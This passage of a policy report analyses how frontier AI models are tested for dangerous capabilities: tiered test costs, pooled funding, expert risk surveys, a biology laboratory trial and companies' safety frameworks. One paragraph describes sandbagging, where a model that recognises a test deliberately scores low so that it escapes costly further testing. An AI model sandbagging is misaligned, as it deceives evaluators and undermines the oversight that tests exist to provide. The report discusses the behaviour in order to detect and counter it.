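Question sets are the easiest thing to share. The forum has offered VCT to developers' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, so each new user benefits from virologists' time that the fund has already paid for. The bacterial set was due to follow after a review of whether publishing it would spread dangerous information. But wider sharing makes the questions more likely to leak into training data, which would spoil the test.

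### Cheap tests first

These savings work best in a tiered approach, with cheap tests for every model and costly ones only where a cheap test can no longer rule out danger. The cut-off for the cheap test has to be low, because a dangerous model that scores below it gets no further testing, whereas the evaluator only wastes some money on another test if a safe model scores above it.

The example below follows one imaginary release. The prices are illustrative, apart from the $880,000 share of a joint trial estimated above.

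| Risk domain | Stage 1: question set or automated suite, $5,000 | Stage 2: expert or on-screen study, or simulated attack, $150,000 | Stage 3: share of a joint trial, $880,000 | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Above cut-off | Novices improve a lot | Joins next trial | $1,035,000 |
| Chemistry | Below cut-off | Not run | Not run | $5,000 |
| Cyber | Above cut-off | Model takes over the network | Not run | $155,000 |
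| Loss of control | Below cut-off | Not run | Not run | $5,000 |
| Manipulation | No cheap test | Not run | Not run | $0 |
| Nuclear | No cheap test | Not run | Not run | $0 |

The evaluator spends $1.2 million, whereas putting the first four domains through all three stages would have cost $4.1 million. In cyber, testing stops after stage 2 because the danger is already clear and the company can add safeguards without waiting for a trial. Biology goes on to stage 3, but the next trial may be months away, so the company has to either release the model with strong safeguards or delay it.

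The approach saves experts' time as well as money. Chemists spend no time on this model beyond their work on the question set. AI graders could also mark some of the stage 2 answers if experts checked a sample.

### When the cheap test fails

The average cost of a domain over many releases is

cost = c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the prices of the three stages, p₁ is the chance that stage 1 can't rule out danger, and p₂ is the same chance for stage 2. If both chances are 30%, a domain costs about $129,000 per release. When the cheap test saturates, p₁ becomes 100%, because every new model scores above the cut-off, and the cost rises to about $419,000. With two of the four domains saturated, $10 million would cover about 9 releases instead of 19.

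Biology is close to this point. The best models already score far above the average virologist on VCT, so a cut-off anywhere near that average would send every leading model to stage 2. An evaluator short of money might raise the cut-off until some models fall below it again. This would restore the savings, but a score below the cut-off would no longer rule out the risk. The sound alternatives are to pay for a harder first-stage test that is still cheap to run, or to accept the higher cost of stage 2.

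A domain with no cheap test is at a disadvantage, because nothing triggers the expensive one. In the example, nothing was spent on manipulation or nuclear risk, and only slightly more on chemistry. Someone looking only at the spending might think all three risks were low, although only chemistry had passed a test. Manipulation can be tested, but the studies tend to be large. Beaumont mentions a UK AISI study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. Even at an assumed $3 each, paying them would cost about $230,000, which is too much for a first check on every model.

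One remedy is to test expensive domains, such as nuclear risk and manipulation, on a schedule, perhaps once a year, regardless of results in other domains. Another is to test them when a model's general ability rises sharply. Scores in different subjects tend to rise together, so a model far ahead of its predecessors in other subjects is a good candidate for the expensive tests. This signal is crude and would miss a model that had improved only in the dangerous subject.

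Low scores can also be misleading, because a model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose (known as sandbagging) and so never reach stage 2. UK AISI has experimented with ways to detect this, according to Beaumont. Until those methods are reliable, evaluators should also run the expensive test on a random sample of the models that score low on the cheap one.

### Who chooses what pooled money pays for?

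One objection to shared tests is that the companies paying for them may also decide which risks get tested. The AI Safety Fund provides some evidence of this. Its second funding round went mainly to biology, cyber and AI agents, the areas its funders already tested most. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents those companies, has managed the fund directly since June 2025.

The timing weakens the objection, though. The fund invited those proposals in late 2024, when the Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, was still running it. The calls covered biosecurity, cyber security, AI agents and synthetic content (such as faked video), so the institute had chosen much the same list. It may have shared the companies' view of the risks, or chosen subjects where enough researchers could apply.

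Companies can pay into a shared fund without choosing its projects. The Alignment Project takes money from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, but UK AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the £27 million. Without a pool, each company would still choose its own tests, and could do so without outside reviewers.

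This protects the choice of project from company influence better than it protects the choice of domain. Companies knew when they joined the Alignment Project that it would fund alignment work, and no comparable pool exists for nuclear or chemical testing. A pooled fund could fix each domain's share before taking any money, as the European Commission did with its six lots, and let people outside the companies set the shares. A company that didn't want to pay for manipulation tests could still leave the fund, unless a law made contributions compulsory.

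## How closely does testing match the size of each risk?

Setting each domain's share of a testing budget in advance requires some idea of how large the shares should be. One approach, from the ISO 31000 risk management standard, is to weigh how bad a harm would be by how likely it is, and to allocate effort in proportion. Testers may not work that way. Three explanations could account for the uneven coverage, and each leads to testable predictions.

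If testing matches the size of each risk, the domains that independent experts rate most dangerous should get the most tests. Testing in a domain should also increase when models become more dangerous in it, even if the tests cost the same.

If testing depends on available resources, coverage should fall as costs and clearance requirements rise. Of two equally dangerous domains, the one that is cheaper to test should get more tests.

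If testing follows partners, coverage should change when an outside organisation arrives or leaves, even though neither the danger nor the price has changed.

More than one of these can be true, so the most informative cases are those where the predictions differ.

### What experts think is most dangerous

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 AI risks, conducted between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew well, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm by 2030. The top level, catastrophic, covered harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Between the survey's three rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their own.

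On average, they gave a 21% chance of catastrophe from "weapons and cyberattacks" if companies and governments carried on as they were. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the figure fell to 12%, tied with "dangerous capabilities" for the highest of any risk.

These ratings are less useful for judging tests than they seem, because each category combines several risks. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers cyber attacks, autonomous weapons, and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A cyber attack could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone, so cyber might account for most of the 21% or very little of it. The survey therefore can't show whether experts think biological weapons are more dangerous than nuclear weapons, which is the comparison the risk explanation needs most. "Dangerous capabilities" is broader still, and includes deception, persuasion, weapon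 design and a model's ability to spread copies of itself.

The experts rated the other two domains separately. They gave AI misalignment, the closest category to loss of control, a 9% chance of catastrophe with precautions. They gave disinformation and influence, the closest to manipulation, between 5% and 10%. But when Saeri and colleagues asked which three risks worried them most, 22% chose disinformation and influence, which put it third of the 24. Manipulation therefore ranks low by estimated chance of catastrophe but high among the experts' main worries.

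The five risks that the experts rated most severe included the concentration of power and reckless competition between developers. Both depend on how companies and governments behave, so no test of a model could measure them, even in a programme that matched its testing to the size of each risk.

The February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues describes how much evidence there is for each risk but doesn't rank them. Criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyber attacks. People had used AI for manipulation, though not yet widely. For biological and chemical weapons, the main uncertainty was how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the work still held attackers back. AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. The report has no section on nuclear weapons.

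Ranking risks by evidence of harm today would therefore put manipulation above loss of control, the reverse of their order in the tests that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may still have taken risk into account, because a company worried about the next few years could reasonably test most for something that models can't yet do. Whether testing matches risk depends on whether "risk" means today's harm or a possible catastrophe.

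### How well did experts predict the Active Site trial?

The ratings also depend on experts estimating danger well, and the Active Site laboratory trial gave a rare chance to check whether they do. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts.

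The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would finish the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists, who probably knew the work best, were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters were the most accurate, at about 8% and 16%, but even they expected three times the actual success rate with AI. With such small groups, these differences could be due to chance.

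The virologists came closer in predicting how much AI would help. Their forecasts implied that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters' forecasts implied that AI would double it. Active Site's best estimate across all five tasks was a 42% rise, though with a very wide margin of error. The virologists seem to have misjudged how hard the work is for a beginner more than they misjudged the AI's effect.

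This is a reason for caution about the larger survey, in which Saeri and colleagues also had people rate risks in their own fields. They acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Exaggeration would not affect the ranking if every specialist exaggerated by the same factor, but biology would rank too high if virologists exaggerated more than security engineers.

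Parry and colleagues also asked how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%. The differences between domains in the larger survey, such as 12% against 9%, are much smaller.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results, and their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues say in their summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly, but by their own count only 26 did, while 30 made no change and nine raised theirs. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, so the trial result alone may have had an even smaller effect.

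The forecasters expected to react more strongly to bad news. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median forecast of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%, about four times the figure for a 5% success rate. So they thought that laboratory skill mattered, but that a tenfold rise in the success rate would not make an outbreak ten times as likely.

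The original 0.3% multiplied by five is roughly 1.5% over five years, compared with 21% for weapons and cyber attacks in the larger survey. The two questions are too different for either figure to disprove the other, since the 21% also covers cyber attacks and uses a lower financial threshold. Still, someone setting a budget could get very different answers depending on which group she asked.

### Six domains side by side

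The table lists the ratings alongside cost, clearance and coverage. The costs are rough estimates from earlier sections, and coverage includes only published testing.

| Risk domain | Experts' chance of catastrophe by 2030, with precautions | Cost of a realistic test | Clearance needed? | Published coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12% for all weapons and cyber attacks together | $1.9 million for a laboratory trial | No | High, mostly on screen |
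| Chemistry | Same 12% | Unknown, probably similar to biology | No | Low |
| Nuclear and radiological | Same 12% | Unknown | Yes | Almost none |
| Cyber | Same 12% | Under $5,000 in computing for a repeat | Only for classified tests | High |
| Manipulation | 5–10% | Perhaps $230,000 to pay participants in a very large study | No | Low |
| Loss of control | 9% | Perhaps under $50,000 in computing | No | High |

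Biology best supports the explanation that developers choose what to test based on risk. A realistic biology trial costs hundreds of times as much as rerunning a set of cyber tasks, yet developers test biology about as much as cyber, apparently because they are concerned about biological weapons. But cost seems to have determined the kind of test they chose, since OpenAI ran all its biology tests for Astra on a computer.

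Nuclear risk fits the resource explanation, because it has almost no published tests and differs from biological risk mainly in that testing it requires security clearance. The risk explanation could also account for the lack of tests, because a chatbot can't supply uranium. The partner explanation has some support too. Anthropic and OpenAI worked under the same law with models of similar ability, but in 2024 Anthropic had the NNSA as a tester, while OpenAI could test only the unclassified part of the risk.

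Losing a partner explains less. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left nuclear weapons off its list of priority risks, but the order to drop Claude came on 27 February, too late to have shaped that list.

Cyber tests are cheap to repeat and many experts consider cyber capabilities dangerous, so cyber would be heavily tested whether risk or resources set the priorities. Events after April 2026 better distinguish the two explanations. Trump ordered the classified cyber benchmark within two months of Mythos Preview's success on UK AISI's simulated network. Cyber tests hadn't become any cheaper, so the change in priority looks like a response to danger.

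Concern about biological risks rose at about the same time but did not lead to a classified benchmark, perhaps because no agency was as ready to build one as the NSA was for cyber. Rising danger may lead to more testing only where the people and tools are already in place.

Manipulation and loss of control are useful to compare because testing for them doesn't require a security clearance. The experts gave them fairly similar chances of causing a catastrophe, but OpenAI reported at least 19 tests for loss of control and none for manipulation. Cost can't be the whole reason, since even a very large persuasion study might cost only an eighth as much as the Active Site trial.

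Persuasion can be measured. Bengio and colleagues list a study with 8,221 participants in which AI-written political propaganda changed people's agreement by 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. Researchers disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation, so a developer may not know what score should cause concern, but loss of control has few agreed thresholds either.

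The staff that developers already employ may be a better explanation. An AI researcher can write a test for loss of control and run it overnight, but a persuasion study needs recruiters, ethical approval and behavioural scientists. Developers also have more reason to worry about their own agents, which have already caused them expensive problems. This is a guess, because no developer has published the costs and priorities behind its choice.

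Scale AI's willingness to build DualChem affected how soon a chemistry test appeared, though Scale says the government chose the subject. Partners seem to have more influence over which models get outside tests than over which domains get tested. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September, the institute could not test the model before launch in any domain, regardless of each domain's danger or testing cost.

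### What developers' own rules say

Companies' written safety policies provide more direct evidence than a comparison of domains. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria for managing risk. Nine of the companies monitored only two to four risk domains. Google DeepMind was the only one to cover cyber offence, CBRN weapons, manipulation and automated AI research. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios, so outsiders can't check whether it ranked them by size.

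The reasons that companies do give support different explanations. Cohere, a Canadian developer, left out nuclear and radiological risk, and the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves, because it thought the research was too immature. Meta and OpenAI included a risk only if it was measurable. At these three companies, a risk could be left out partly because nobody knew how to test it well, which is close to what the resource explanation predicts.

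Anthropic chooses risks where the damage would be high and likely, AI has a clear role beyond other technologies, and the scenarios seem reasonable in the light of history. It also considers whether work on one threat helps with others, and whether there would be early warning. Its criteria don't mention how easy a risk is to test. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or done little damage, unless there is reason to think AI will change that. This could explain why nuclear terrorism is missing from its list, though biological attacks have been rare too. Anthropic also says it focuses on a few risks to avoid "spreading ourselves thin", so limited staff and time affect how many risks make the list, even though the criteria rank them by danger.

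These are stated policies, and companies may have other reasons in practice. Several policies have also changed since Stelling and colleagues reviewed them. Still, three companies say in their rules that the difficulty of testing affects the choice, which is good evidence that it does.

### Why the question is hard to settle

Six domains are too few to settle the question statistically. The rankings by risk and by coverage would need a correlation of about 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match, to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. Nobody can calculate the actual correlation properly, because the largest survey gives four of the six domains a single shared rating.

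Funders also spend more on risks they consider serious. On-screen biology tests are cheap to run partly because the AI Safety Fund had already paid virologists to write questions. Earlier worry about biology therefore helped produce the specialists and tests that make it easier to cover today. Testing that seems to depend on available resources could reflect how people judged the risks a few years ago.

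To separate the effect of cost on testing from the effect of danger, researchers would need a change in cost that had nothing to do with danger. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon came close to being one, because it threatened work on testing AI for nuclear risks, and the reasons were unrelated to nuclear weapons. The results of that testing were secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it stopped.

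Secret tests are most common in the domains that need clearances, so a count of published tests makes those domains look more neglected than they are. If NNSA has been testing every leading model, nuclear risk could be one of the better-covered domains, and the resource explanation would lose its strongest example. Bengio and colleagues write that developers also withhold some biological and chemical results, so the table may understate coverage of those domains too.

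The obstacles that make a risk hard to test may also make an attack hard to carry out. A novice who can't grow cells in a trial probably couldn't grow them at home. Anyone building a nuclear bomb has to find fissile material, whether or not a model can explain the design. The barrier is low for both testers and attackers in cyber, where an attempt that costs a tester $100 in computing would cost an attacker about the same. If testing is expensive mainly where attacks are difficult, low coverage in those domains could match low risk, even though nobody planned it.

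However, some barriers stop only testers, because people planning an attack don't ask permission. Ethics boards can refuse a trial, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a study of AI help with weapons could accidentally break the Biological or Chemical Weapons Convention. Secrecy keeps weapon designs from private evaluators and most attackers, but not from a government with its own designers.

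Testers also need more successes than attackers do. Nine of the 153 people in the Active Site trial finished the core tasks, which was too few to show whether AI had helped. Nine successes would be plenty for an attacker, or for a loose movement of people trying separately. The nine shouldn't be counted as potential weapon-makers, because the tasks were harmless and the organisers supplied all the materials. But a low success rate makes a trial much more expensive without removing the danger.

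### Should the cost of a test affect the choice?

Taking cost into account can be good practice. Saeri and colleagues say their ranking leaves out how easy each risk is to reduce, and that decision-makers might want to concentrate on risks that are both severe and fixable. A test's value is roughly the chance that its result changes a decision, multiplied by the harm the new decision would prevent.

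Suppose AI poses $10 billion of expected harm through biology and $2 billion through cyber attacks, and a test in either domain has a 1% chance of leading to safeguards that prevent half of that domain's harm. The biology test is then worth $50 million and the cyber test $10 million. If the biology test costs $1.9 million and the cyber test $4,000, the biology test prevents about $26 of expected harm per dollar and the cyber test about $2,500. An evaluator with only $4,000 should clearly choose the cyber test, although biology poses five times the expected harm.

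The biology test is still worth 26 times its price, so an evaluator with $2 million should run both tests. Cost is a good reason to test cyber first, but not to skip biology. To justify leaving out a domain completely, a company would have to show that no test it could run would change its decision. OpenAI is partly making this claim when it requires that a risk be measurable. For nuclear weapons, the claim may be true of a company without cleared experts, but it isn't true of a government that has them.

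The case against giving cost much weight is that a neglected domain can stay neglected. If nobody tests it, there are no alarming results, and without them it is hard to argue for a budget. Tests also get cheaper after someone has paid for the first one, as happened in virology, so a tester who always picks the cheapest domain never learns how cheap the others could become. Attackers can also choose the least-watched route, though most probably know little about which risks companies test.

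Developers also can't weigh the cost of testing for a risk they haven't thought of. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10% on that criterion.

Developers could at least say whether they leave a domain out because they think the risk is small, because they can't measure it, or because the law forbids testing it. This would cost almost nothing and make the three explanations much easier to test. In SaferAI's ratings, only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they had left out, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy.
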